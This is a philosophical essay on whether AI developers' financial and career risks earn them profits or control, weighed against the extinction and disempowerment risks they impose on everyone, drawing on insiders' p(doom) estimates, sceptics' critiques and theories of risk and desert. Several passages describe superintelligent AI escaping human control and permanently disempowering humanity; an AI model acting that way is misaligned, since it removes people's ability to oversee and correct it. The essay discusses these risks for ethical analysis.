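# The risks AI developers take, the catastrophic risks they impose, and what they can claim in return

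## Which risks do AI developers take themselves, and which do they impose on others?

A small number of private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several of them are working toward superintelligence, AI that outdoes people at practically every kind of thinking. In September 2026, TheWrap put spending on this work at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Investors could lose their money, and the people who do the work could waste their careers. Many of these people think superintelligence might kill everyone, or leave humanity alive with no say over its own future.

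The philosophy of risk is the part of ethics concerned with when someone may expose others to danger, and what someone who runs a danger may ask for in return. It distinguishes chosen risks, where the possible loss falls on the person who decided to run the risk, from imposed risks, where it falls on people who did not. One act can involve both. A mountaineer who climbs alone above an empty valley takes a chosen risk. If there is a village in the valley and her climbing could bring the slope down on it, she also imposes a risk on the villagers.

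### The argument from risk-taking

People often defend large fortunes by pointing to the losses their owners first risked, as when a founder mortgaged the house or an investor backed a company nobody else would fund. The same defence can be applied to AI.

1. AI developers (founders, staff and investors) staked money, careers and reputations on a technology that might have come to nothing.
2. Someone who bears a risk in order to bring about a good outcome earns a claim on that outcome if it arrives.
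3. So if advanced AI turns out well, its developers may claim more of the resulting wealth, or more control over the technology, than people who staked nothing.

This argument is reconstructed from the general defence of profit, not quoted from a developer or investor. Step 1 is a factual claim and is largely true. Step 2 is a moral principle that holds at best under certain conditions, since someone who risks their savings on a pointless stunt deserves little in return. Step 3 follows only if no other risk is relevant.

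The objection from imposed risk is that AI developers staked other people's lives without asking, as well as something of their own. Suppose a gambler bets his savings and wins. Most people would let him keep the winnings. Now suppose he had also secretly staked his neighbours' houses on the bet. The neighbours lost nothing because he won, but they still have a complaint, and his willingness to risk his own savings does not answer it. They might also object to letting him choose the next bet.

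In September 2026, several critics objected that AI developers were endangering other people. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives". The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), compared AI executives to the bankers of 2008, saying that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. A column on TechCentral.ie blamed the people "imposing AI upon us all". These complaints are about danger, and how they affect the developers' claims on wealth and control is a separate question.

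Step 3 also conflates a claim to income with a claim to control. A claim to income is a moral right to keep the profits of an activity. A claim to control is a moral right to decide how a thing is built and used, even when others object. Property law often separates the two. Holders of non-voting shares receive dividends without a say in how the company is run, and trustees manage assets for the benefit of others. A landlord can keep the rent from a building even if the planning authority forbids her to enlarge it. So even if risking money earns a financial return, it takes a further argument to show that it also earns authority over a technology that endangers third parties.

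### Who chose each risk, and who bears it

| Risk | Who chose it | Who bears it | Can they leave, hedge or insure? | Who gains if all goes well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invested capital | Investors, founders, staff paid partly in shares | The same people, up to the sum invested; savers whose funds hold the shares | Largely: they can spread their money and, where a market exists, sell | Shareholders |
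| Careers | Researchers and executives | The same people and their households | They can resign, sometimes losing shares they have not yet earned | Staff, through pay and shares |
| Reputation | Founders, executives, prominent researchers | The same people | They can resign or dissent in public; insurance covers little of it | The same people |
| Legal liability | The company's managers | The company and its insurers; beyond their means, the injured | Companies can insure up to a limit; the injured mostly cannot in advance | Shareholders; customers through the product |
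| Extinction | Developers, their backers, governments that allow the work | Everyone alive, developers included; future generations never exist | No | Shareholders first; everyone else as far as the benefits spread |
| Disempowerment | Developers, their backers, governments that allow the work | Everyone who survives, and their descendants | No, though some may believe that wealth protects them | Shareholders first; everyone else as far as the benefits spread |

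In the top three rows, the people who chose the risk are mostly the ones who bear it, and they can get out of it. The risks in the bottom two rows fall on billions of people who had no part in the choice and cannot escape. Legal liability is an awkward middle case because of how companies work.

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares and no more, whatever the company owes to others. Suppose investors put $20 billion into a company that is equally likely to end up worth $100 billion or to cause $300 billion of damage and go bankrupt with nothing left. The investors' expected gain is $30 billion (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 20), while the expected loss for the people exposed to the damage is $150 billion (0.5 × 300). The venture destroys $120 billion on average, yet it is profitable on average for its shareholders. These figures are invented, but part of the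 possible loss falls on others whenever the damage could exceed the company's assets and insurance.

The rule protects shareholders only in their role as shareholders, so an executive who personally commits a wrong can still be sued, and the injured can claim against the company's assets. Insurance can cover some losses beyond those assets. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists and prominent critics of AI extinction forecasts, notes that the insurance market Lloyd's has warned of cyber losses that could "greatly exceed what the insurance market is able to absorb". The injured would bear the uncovered part of such losses without having been paid to take on the risk.

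AI developers have financial stakes of their own, and some people have given them up. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested (become his to keep). He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but by November he had pledged to donate his equity, according to a passing mention in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. The same issue reports Anthropic's initial public offering, the first sale of a company's shares on the stock market, which lets early backers sell their shares, usually after a waiting period. A researcher can resign and an investor can sell, but both remain exposed to the risks in the last two rows of the table. Resigning ended Coxon's financial stake in Anthropic's success but did not change his exposure to superintelligence.

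Developers share the risk of extinction with everyone else, and a developer might cite this as a sign of good faith. It should count for something against the suspicion that he does not care, but it does little to support his claim to something in return. Even if ten thousand people made the decisions that matter, their own lives would be about one in 800,000 of the lives at stake. Véliz doubts that executives fully feel even their own share of the risk, since many of them may think their fortunes and bunkers make them safer than they are.

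### Two different catastrophes

Extinction is the death of every human being. No one would be left to complain, sue or rebuild, and no future generations would be born. Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future. People would survive and might even live well, but AI systems, perhaps pursuing aims that nobody intended, would make the major decisions, and people could not regain control.

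Extinction and disempowerment are different kinds of harm. Extinction would take people's lives and everything that depends on being alive, while disempowerment would take away their self-government. The victims of disempowerment could in principle receive something in return, but no payment would restore what they lost. Even if generous material benefits made humanity rich, people would still have a grievance about being permanently powerless.

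People can also give extinction and permanent disempowerment very different probabilities. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous researcher on a major AI lab's alignment team, which works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, gave a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it causes permanent disempowerment. Even if the 85% includes every extinction, that leaves at least 60% for futures in which people are alive but not in charge. One researcher's guess is weak evidence of the actual risk, but it shows that an extinction figure can greatly understate what a person fears. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI alignment chief who joined the company's board in September 2026, also distinguishes the two. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes a post in which he expected humanity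 to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence without more robust alignment, and added that most people could die if that happened.

### What insiders say about the danger

People in the field call their personal estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe "p(doom)", and press reports mix up who gave which estimate and what each one measures.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a phrase that covers many outcomes short of extinction. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also credits him with a range of 10–25% for civilizational catastrophe, without saying where he gave it. The article then treats that range as an estimate of the same risk as other people's extinction figures, although civilizational catastrophe is a broader category.

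Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026 (Fortune, 2026). He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of 2030. This is testimony about his colleagues' beliefs, and his thread, as the Turkish paper Yeniçağ printed it in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, puts no percentage on the danger. On control, he wrote that joining a race to superintelligence was an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports his charge that the safety work at both companies is inadequate to the pressure it operates under, though he did not call it fake.

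The widely quoted estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade came from Evan Hubinger, who still leads Anthropic's alignment science team. He gave it as his own estimate in a reply to Coxon on X, where he also wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" TheWrap quotes the rest, which many reports left out. Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low. He worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and he says Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align it. The Irish Times combined the two posts and reported a "whistleblower" forecast of more than 10% by 2030, which attaches Hubinger's estimate to Coxon's date and shortens his timeframe from ten years to four.

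Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, posted in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He said they carry on because of commercial incentives and fear of less responsible rivals. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, told BBC Newsnight in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though he also said nobody knows how to estimate it.

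Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, then released interviews in which current and former lab employees gave their personal views on existential risk. Mowshowitz notes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that such interviews come mostly from former staff, because the labs discourage current staff from talking, chiefly through cultural pressure. People who quit over the danger are more likely to think the risk is high, so the interviews cannot show what the typical employee thinks. The employees who stay silent could be worried or relaxed. Marks's remark about seniority suggests that a fair number are worried, but it is one man's impression of his workplace.

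The evidence suggests the warnings are sincere. Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for the stock market when the warnings appeared, and *Doomsday tech*, an AFP explainer in Prothom Alo, reports the suspicion that frightening claims make AI look powerful and worth investing in. But Coxon gave up unvested shares to speak out, and a company that wanted its staff to publicize the danger would hardly discourage them from discussing it. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who have good reason to welcome a cynical explanation, think the warnings are sincere but wrong.

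### The sceptics' case

Sincere belief is weak evidence when the believers have no good way of finding out whether they are right. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, goes through the ways a forecaster might justify a probability estimate to someone who doubts it. In September 2026 they reposted it with a new introduction and added "(still)" before "too unreliable" in the title, arguing that today's estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones.

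One way to estimate the probability of extinction from AI is to count past cases, as car insurers do, but there are none. The stand-ins forecasters use, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, don't show whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroid impacts because they have seen thousands of small ones and can model how frequency falls as size grows, but nobody has a comparable model of technical progress and government. Forecasters therefore rely on judgement, and their judgements vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. The median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record on other questions, put it at 0.38%.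 A quarter of the experts said 12% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' rationales as ordinary speculation, and argue that forecasters "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't settle whose estimates of rare events to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never reports a figure below 1% and so exaggerates every smaller risk, some of them enormously. Detecting this with 95% confidence by comparing their scores would take roughly a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. A person could therefore have an excellent record on elections and wars and still overstate the chance of extinction ten-thousandfold without anyone noticing. Narayanan and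 Kapoor also see reason to expect errors in that direction, because people who think AI will change the world are the ones who go into AI, and a high p(doom) signals commitment within the safety community.

According to IBTimes Australia, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, calls the percentages people give for AI catastrophe gut feelings, and Hinton has described his own figure in almost the same words. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, and that the spread of estimates mostly shows how clueless everyone is. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economics columnist Tim Harford reports on a new project in which AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills around a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

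This is a strong criticism of the numbers, but the moral objection doesn't depend on an exact number. It requires only a chance of catastrophe too large to ignore, and with eight billion lives at stake, even a small chance is enough. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% implies about 30 million expected deaths (0.0038 × 8 billion). A chemical plant with a thousandth of that expected toll, about 30,000 deaths, would struggle to get a licence.

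The 0.38% figure is a guess too, but not knowing the odds of a danger does not make it safe to impose. Andrew Lohn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, grants that there is little empirical evidence, but argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that policymakers have ways to handle uncertainty other than asking experts for a probability. Narayanan himself, talking to Yascha Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), counted existential threats among the "valid things to worry about", though he expects AI's large effects to take decades.

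Developers' beliefs about the risk also matter. A man who points what he believes is a loaded gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger does wrong even if the gun is empty. Similarly, an executive who privately puts the chance of extinction at one in ten and keeps developing AI cannot excuse himself by citing sceptics who have not persuaded him. But this is an objection to his conduct, and it is weaker than the complaint of people he actually endangered.

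If the sceptics are right in a stronger sense, and the chance of extinction or disempowerment is close to zero, the bottom two rows of the table drop out, along with most of the objection. The remaining dangers are of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor accept, such as cascading cyberattacks and AI's amplification of biological risks. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is critical of doom forecasts, likewise warns that governments and criminals can do terrible damage with AI tools that have no will of their own. Those harms would still fall on people who never chose them, but there would be survivors, courts and some prospect of compensation. AI developers would then be in roughly the same position as the owners of other hazardous industries, with about as good an argument from risk-taking.

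## When does taking a risk earn someone a reward or a right?

Even for an ordinary hazardous business, the argument from risk-taking depends on the moral premise that someone who bears a risk to bring about a good outcome earns a claim on that outcome. Some defenders of this premise treat risk as a cost, like labour or materials, which the people who benefit ought to repay. Others think risk matters only because it leads to a contribution, so the reward is for making other people better off. Still others argue that the risk-taker accepted a fair gamble and may keep the winnings because those were the terms.

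The basis for a risk-taker's claim affects how much they can ask for. Compensation for a burden is limited to the size of that burden. A reward for contribution grows with the benefit to others, regardless of the size of the risk. A gambler can keep whatever the agreed terms promised, even if he suffered little and helped nobody.

### Is profit a repayment for bearing risk?

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), tried to explain why business owners make any profit beyond ordinary wages, rent and interest. If everyone knew the future, firms would bid against one another for workers, land and machines until these cost as much as the product would sell for, leaving the owner nothing. In reality, the owner promises workers and suppliers fixed payments in advance, betting that sales will bring in more, and his profit or loss is the difference. An owner who owes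 them $8 million keeps $2 million if the product sells for $10 million, but has to cover a $1 million loss himself if it sells for $7 million.

Knight traced true profit to uncertainty that nobody can remove by pooling many cases, above all uncertainty about how good the owner's own judgement is. Predictable losses don't produce profit in this sense, because a firm that knows roughly how many of its bottles will break can count the breakage as an ordinary expense, and an insurer can do the same with fires. Companies trying to build superintelligence face a lot of the kind of uncertainty Knight meant, since there are no past attempts to learn from.

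Knight rejected the idea that profit is the wage for an unpleasant service, calling it "inaccurate to speak of profit as the reward of risk-taking". A person deciding whether to start a business has only the prospect of profit to go on, and the actual profit depends partly on luck. Knight also doubted that the service was so unpleasant. He thought businesses taken together lost money, because the people who start them overrate their luck and abilities, like being their own boss and hang on too long. On average, he wrote, such a person "pays something for the privilege" of taking the risk. He admitted that the statistics were inconclusive, and American business a century ago is a poor guide to venture capital now. But someone who would have paid for the chance to build superintelligence doesn't have much of a burden to be compensated for.

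Matt Bruenig's 2014 blog post *Capitalism does not reward risk* attacked the link between risk and return more directly. It answered the economist Noah Smith, who had suggested that capitalism should reward either hard work or risk-taking. Bruenig pointed out that when two people make equally risky investments, one can get a large return while the other loses everything he put in.

To put larger numbers on his example, suppose Ana and Ben each invest $1 million in a different start-up. Each start-up has a 10% chance of returning $20 million and otherwise returns nothing. Ana's succeeds and Ben's fails, so she is $19 million richer and he is $1 million poorer. They took the same risk, so if the return were a reward for risk, they would have received the same amount. In a later post, *Desert and Capitalism Again*, Bruenig adds a third person, who keeps the same sum under the mattress. She takes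 no risk and still ends up better off than Ben.

Critics told Bruenig that unequal results are what risk means, and that capital markets would stop working if everyone who took the same risk got the same return. He agrees with both points and thinks they support his argument. He denies only that risk-taking explains why anyone deserves their returns, and isn't proposing to equalize them.

His example refutes the idea that risk earned Ana her $20 million, but it doesn't show that risk earned her nothing. Ana and Ben each paid $1 million for a 10% chance of $20 million. That chance was worth $2 million on average, so by that measure they did equally well before the results came in. Compensating them for the risk would take less than $2 million each. A 10% chance of $10 million would have been a fair bet for $1 million, so the other $10 million could only compensate them for disliking the risk.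 They could also have avoided most of that risk by pooling their investments with others. If a hundred investors share a hundred independent start-ups of this kind, each can expect $2 million back, and the chance of losing money drops from 90% to about 2%.

### Do investors earn profits by helping other people?

In *Giving Capitalists Their Due* (2005), Stephen Kershnar argues that capitalists generally deserve their profits because they contribute to other people's welfare, but he denies that risk by itself earns anything. People who play the lottery, or who invest in mining for gold where there is little evidence of any, take extreme risks but seem to deserve little for it. He notes that N. Scott Arnold and John Christman both make this point in an earlier exchange about deserved profit.

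Arnold's *Why Profits Are Deserved* (1987) argues that what people deserve within an institution depends on which rules best achieve its purpose. The market's purpose is to direct scarce resources to where consumers want them, and entrepreneurs profit by moving resources that are in the wrong place. The best rule for a market lets entrepreneurs keep their profits and makes them bear their losses, so on Arnold's view that is what they deserve. In Kershnar's summary, the rule works because it motivates people to produce efficiently, gives more resources to those who have used them well and shows competitors how to do the same.

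Arnold's argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that a rule is useful to the claim that people deserve what the rule gives them. Kershnar objects that the argument bases desert on the effects of letting people keep their profits, when desert should depend on something they did. If economists found that a 50% tax on large profits guided investment just as well, Arnold's entrepreneurs would deserve half as much. The argument also gives AI developers little support if their work is as dangerous as many of them think. Letting investors keep their profits would then encourage ventures that on average destroy more than they create, and Arnold's reasoning would favour a different rule.

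In *Entrepreneurs, Profits, and Deserving Market Shares*, a 1988 reply, Christman wrote that entrepreneurs "deserve neither their profits nor their losses". He argues that a profit has to be the right size to be deserved, just as someone can deserve praise without deserving the particular praise on offer. But the size of a profit depends on how badly customers want the product and how close rivals are to selling it too. A company that launches a new drug with no competitor in sight will make far more than it would if a rival launched the same drug a month later, yet its customers get the same medicine and pay more for it. Christman leaves open whether entrepreneurs may keep their profits for some other reason, such as entitlement or the general good.

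Kershnar answers with a comparison from baseball. A starting player is worth more to his team if his backup is bad, though the bad backup isn't part of what he contributes. In the same way, demand and competition are the circumstances in which an entrepreneur helps people. Christman also objects that entrepreneurs don't control these circumstances, and Kershnar replies that nobody controls everything that makes their achievements possible, such as their ability to make an effort.

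Marks, the Anthropic researcher, said that AI developers carry on partly because they fear less responsible rivals. If those rivals would build the same technology, then in the baseball comparison the developers are like a player with a good backup. Most of the benefits would have come without them, and their contribution is the difference between their version and the rival's. That difference could be large if their version is much safer, but it is not the whole value of advanced AI.

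Kershnar's own case for deserved profit has four steps.

1. Entrepreneurs make extra profit by finding cheaper ways to produce and distribute things.
2. Lower costs let buyers get the same or better goods for less, so more people get what they want.
3. People mostly want what is good for them, so getting more of it makes them better off.
4. It is fitting that someone who creates economic value for others receives economic value in return, roughly in proportion.

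Kershnar claims only a general correlation between profit and contribution, and he assumes without argument that the market respects people's rights. Applied to AI, his argument is weakest at steps 2 and 3, which count only the buyers. A company's revenue depends on what its customers will pay, which doesn't reflect the dangers to everybody else. Kershnar's ideal market has no such side effects, but real markets do. Most side effects only weaken the link between profit and welfare, but a serious chance of extinction could reverse it. He accepts that someone who reduces the general welfare deserves to lose wealth, but after an extinction nobody would be left to lose it or receive it.

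Kershnar judges contribution by results, so his account favours a developer whose gamble succeeds. He thinks a risk that never causes harm matters only insofar as it makes the person who took it blameworthy. In his example, thieves sell stolen licence plates without knowing that gangs use them to get away with shootings. The thieves create a grave danger, but they don't deserve severe punishment for it because they were unaware of it. Developers who put the chance of extinction at 10%, however, are aware of the danger. On this view, a successful developer might deserve a great deal for the benefits and some blame for how he obtained them, and Kershnar expects the two to combine, like forces pulling in different directions.

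Kershnar also uses "deserve" in a modest sense. If a person deserves a benefit, it is better, other things being equal, for her to receive it. He treats whether anyone has a duty to provide it as a separate question. So even if his argument succeeds, it gives people a reason to be glad that a successful developer is rich, but it does not establish a right that they would have to respect.

### What does a fair gamble entitle the winner to?

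The gamble account doesn't need the idea of desert. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that people who start with equal resources may end up unequal through their own choices without injustice. He called the outcome of a deliberate gamble option luck. *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets* (Marc Fleurbaey, 2007) quotes a passage in which Dworkin counts a gamble as deliberate if the person should have anticipated the risk and could have declined it. Brute luck covers risks a person did not deliberately take. Carl Knight's *An Argument for All-Luck Egalitarianism* summarizes the distinction as one between declinable and non-declinable risks.

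Ana can answer Bruenig with the idea of option luck. She and Ben were each entitled to the gamble, a one-in-ten chance of $20 million for $1 million, and each got it. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023), a set of teaching notes, explains the idea with a casino where the lecturer and a colleague play the same game and the colleague wins. The lecturer would gladly swap chips with her, but they are still equal if we count what each brought to the casino and the gamble each took. Dworkin adds that if winners had to share with losers, nobody would gamble, and people who prefer a risky life could not have one.

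Fleurbaey disagrees, arguing that we can hold people "responsible for gambling, but not for winning or losing", because nobody controls luck. He also thinks we can't defend Ben's loss as part of the life he wanted, since people may like gambling but hardly anyone likes losing. Fleurbaey reports the more radical view of Julian Le Grand, who would have the lucky compensate the unlucky until everyone who took the same risk ends up with the average. With enough investors like Ana and Ben, each would end up with about $2 million. Fleurbaey concedes that a rule like this would amount to banning low-stakes gambling, and that governments may have to allow some risky activities. Andrew Williams sides with Dworkin in *How Gifts and Gambles Preserve Justice* (2013), answering the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that inequalities due to luckier choices are never just without qualification. Williams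 argues that choice can sometimes make an inequality just, not merely legitimate.

Even if Dworkin and Williams are right, Ana can claim only what she was due under the terms on which she invested. Suppose the government had announced a 40% tax on gains before she bought the shares. She would have come out $11.4 million ahead when she won, and the gamble would still have been worth taking, with an average gain of $240,000 (0.1 × 11.4 − 0.9 × 1). She could hardly complain about a tax she knew of when she invested, though she could if it were introduced after she won. Dworkin's argument also depends on people starting with equal resources, and few people have the money or connections to buy into an AI company at its early prices.

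### Which conditions must the risk-taker meet?

The accounts differ on why a risk-taker earns anything, but they assume similar conditions. The stake must be the risk-taker's own. If an embezzler bets a client's money on a horse and wins, he hasn't earned the winnings, whoever ends up owning them. The other parties must have agreed to the bet, as the bookmaker did. Losses must fall on the person who chose the risk, or on someone who knowingly accepted them, like a bank that lends at interest.

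The activity must also be permissible. A smuggler risks his boat and his freedom, but that gives customs officers no reason to let him keep the cargo. In an example from Kershnar, two people each take a car that its owner isn't using and pass it to a poor family that badly needs it. One repossesses the car lawfully after the owner stops making payments, and the other steals it. The families gain equally, but Kershnar thinks the thief probably deserves nothing. So even if desert is based on contribution, it matters how the person made the contribution.

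| Condition | Invested capital | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The stake is the gambler's own | Mostly holds: investors risk their own money, or money that savers entrusted to them | Fails: a developer can stake his own life, but the venture stakes everyone's |
| The other parties agreed | Holds for investors, lenders and staff | Fails for nearly everyone exposed, unless somebody could agree on their behalf |
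| Losses fall on those who chose the risk | Holds up to the sum invested; limited liability can leave larger losses with others | Fails: nearly all the lives lost would belong to people who didn't choose |
| The activity is permissible | Depends on what the money pays for | Disputed |

Invested capital does well on every row of the table except the last. An investor who buys shares in an AI company risks her own money by agreement with the company. But her money pays for work that endangers other people, so her gamble is permissible only if the developers may impose that danger on them.

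A surgeon who saves lives at work and then drives home drunk can take credit for the first and blame for the second, because she has done two separate things. A developer has a weaker case for separating credit for the capital he staked from blame for the danger, because that capital pays off through the same project that endangers everyone else.

These conditions must allow some leeway, since no business meets them perfectly. A bakery's delivery vans endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, but nobody thinks this cancels the baker's claim to her profits. The conditions can require only that outsiders face no more danger than the business may permissibly impose.

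### Does risk-taking ever earn control?

If an AI company's investors met every condition and the technology turned out well, they would have a good claim to income, but the same risk would be a weaker basis for a claim to control. If profit compensates them for a burden they took on, money is enough. Kershnar's argument uses control as a premise. Because capitalists control production, improvements in production are partly their doing, and the reward they earn is economic value. He also holds that a reward has to fit whatever earned it, so winning a track meet doesn't make a student deserve high grades. Authority over a dangerous technology is a poor fit as a reward for making money with it. Good judgement or a public mandate would be a better reason to give someone that authority.

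Taking a risk can earn someone control if the terms include it. Ana's shares may carry votes, because the company and its other shareholders agreed to that. But they could not give her authority to decide what dangers outsiders should face, because they had no such authority themselves.

Frank Knight comes closest to an argument for control. He thought that in a free economy responsibility for losses and control over decisions are inseparable. An owner won't guarantee his workers' wages unless he can direct their work, and the workers won't take his direction without the guarantee. Knight also thought that if efficiency justifies private enterprise, it must be because people make better decisions when they are responsible for the results. An AI developer could similarly argue that his company should decide how to build the technology because it put up the money and will lose it if the technology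 fails.

But Knight's owner can keep his promise to the workers, while no developer can offer anyone a guarantee against extinction. Knight also noticed that people who bear risk often get no control. Workers can lose their health, limbs or lives in a badly run business, and he thought these losses "mean vastly more" than an owner's loss of property. Yet workers don't get to run the business, or even get fair pay for the danger. The only explanation he could see was psychological. Owners are less willing to trust others with their property without a guarantee than workers are to trust others with their lives. This may explain why owners end up in charge, but it doesn't justify the arrangement.

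Developers' possible losses give them authority only if bearing risk earns control, and in that case the eight billion people exposed to extinction would have a far larger claim to it than the investors. On Knight's efficiency argument, control should go with losses because people who stand to lose take more care, and that reason applies whether or not they chose the risk. So the argument doesn't support a developer who might reply that only chosen risk counts and that the public didn't choose its risk.

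A better answer is that billions of people can't run a laboratory. Knight saw this problem with public ownership, where the individual "feels lost in the mass", and thought concentrated private management might well work better. But he also called the large property owner "a social functionary", and thought society would keep private ownership only while it served the public better than the alternatives. On that view, doing the job well could justify keeping developers in charge, but having risked their money would not.

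## When may people be exposed to a danger they did not choose?

Investors' claims to the profits of advanced AI depend on whether companies may expose billions of people to a chance of extinction or disempowerment. The simplest defence of imposing this risk is that humanity is still alive and running its own affairs, so nobody has suffered the harm that critics fear.

### Is it wrong to endanger someone who comes to no harm?

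The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined one person playing Russian roulette on another. In the version in Smith (2024), *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, a man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping person's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the sleeper never finds out. Smith thinks the man has still violated the sleeper's rights. A bystander could have used force to stop him, the state could punish him afterwards, and no amount of enjoyment would justify what he did.

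Philosophers disagree about whether the sleeper has been harmed, a debate Steigleder (2012) reviews in *Risk and Rights*. Claire Finkelstein holds that being at risk is a harm in itself, apart from any harm that follows. Stephen Perry at first denied this. Suppose a toxin makes a quarter of the workers in a factory seriously ill. Each worker's constitution either makes them susceptible or does not, so on Perry's view the 25% describes the group, and the workers who stay healthy have lost nothing. But people can object to the danger without settling that question. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, describes a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian who never notices her. Whether her driving was objectionable is a separate question from whether it harmed the pedestrian.

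John Oberdiek argues that exposing people to risk wrongs them by taking away safe options. It is like laying traps around someone, who then has fewer safe places to walk whether or not she knows it. Steigleder doubts this explanation. A toxin that cannot affect a particular worker takes no safe options away from her, yet her employer should not have exposed her to it. Road crews who dig holes in the pavement do take options away, but nobody minds much if they fence the holes off. So he thinks the danger matters more than the lost options. Neither example carries over to extinction, because nobody would be immune and people would have no way to avoid it.

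Steigleder argues from the right not to be harmed. If other people have a duty not to kill someone, they can't be free to create a chance of killing her whenever they like. He judges that chance by what a reasonable person would have had to assume beforehand. A man who fires a pistol at his companion without knowing whether it is loaded therefore does wrong even if it turns out to be empty. By the same reasoning, superintelligence turning out to be safe would not show that its developers were entitled to build it.

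### The paralysis problem

The paralysis problem is that a strict right against being exposed to any risk of harm, however small, would forbid driving, cooking and most other activities. Smith's example is making toast, which has a chance of perhaps one in billions of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* quotes the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked in 1974 "how slight a probability of a harm that violates someone's rights" would itself violate them.

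One proposal is that people have a right only against risks above a certain threshold. A driver with a one-in-ten chance of hitting a pedestrian is clearly above it, and one with a one-in-a-billion chance is below it. But as *Risk Ethics* points out, nobody has found a credible way to set the threshold, and a fixed threshold ignores the reason for taking the risk. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, argues that someone may drive a little less carefully than usual to get an injured person to hospital, but may not put pedestrians in the same danger just to increase somebody's pleasure.

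Smith thinks thresholds also permit too much. Suppose the limit is one in 500,000. The man with the revolver now picks his gun at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The sleeper's chance of dying is one in 600,000, which is within the limit. Smith thinks it would still be right to stop the man by force.

Spreading a risk over many people causes a similar problem. In an example Smith takes from David McCarthy, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, his one neighbour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious exposure. If he dumps it in a river, each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. A threshold between these two risks would forbid dumping it in the pond but allow dumping it in the river, although the second has a nearly two-in-three chance of exposing at least one person.

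With extinction, the number of people at risk matters even more. If a project has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, each person faces the same odds as the people by the river. But the man at the river can expect to expose one person, while the project exposes everyone, for an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. Considering only the risk to each individual would miss this difference.

This doesn't make a threshold a good defence for AI developers. A one-in-ten chance of extinction, the kind of figure some insiders give, is close to the odds of ordinary Russian roulette. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about one in 260, nearly four times the risk to the neighbour at the pond. That figure covers all AI work until 2100, so a single company's share would be smaller. But if each company only had to keep its own share below the threshold, ten companies could all comply while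 together exposing the public to nearly ten times the permitted risk.

McCarthy abandons thresholds. He holds that every risk infringes a right, but that people may infringe rights when they have strong enough reasons, as when someone takes a stranger's medicine to save a life. On this view, a person who makes toast infringes her neighbours' rights, but the toast is a good enough reason. Smith reports the common objection that this gives rights too little weight. McCarthy also proposes that people who impose risks should owe compensation. The philosopher Sune Holm has examined both replies and concludes that neither solves the paralysis problem. He thinks thresholds fail because nobody has an adequate account of where the line falls, and that McCarthy's compensation rule brings the paralysis back. That could happen because, if every slight risk created a debt, someone who drove across a city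 would owe something to thousands of strangers.

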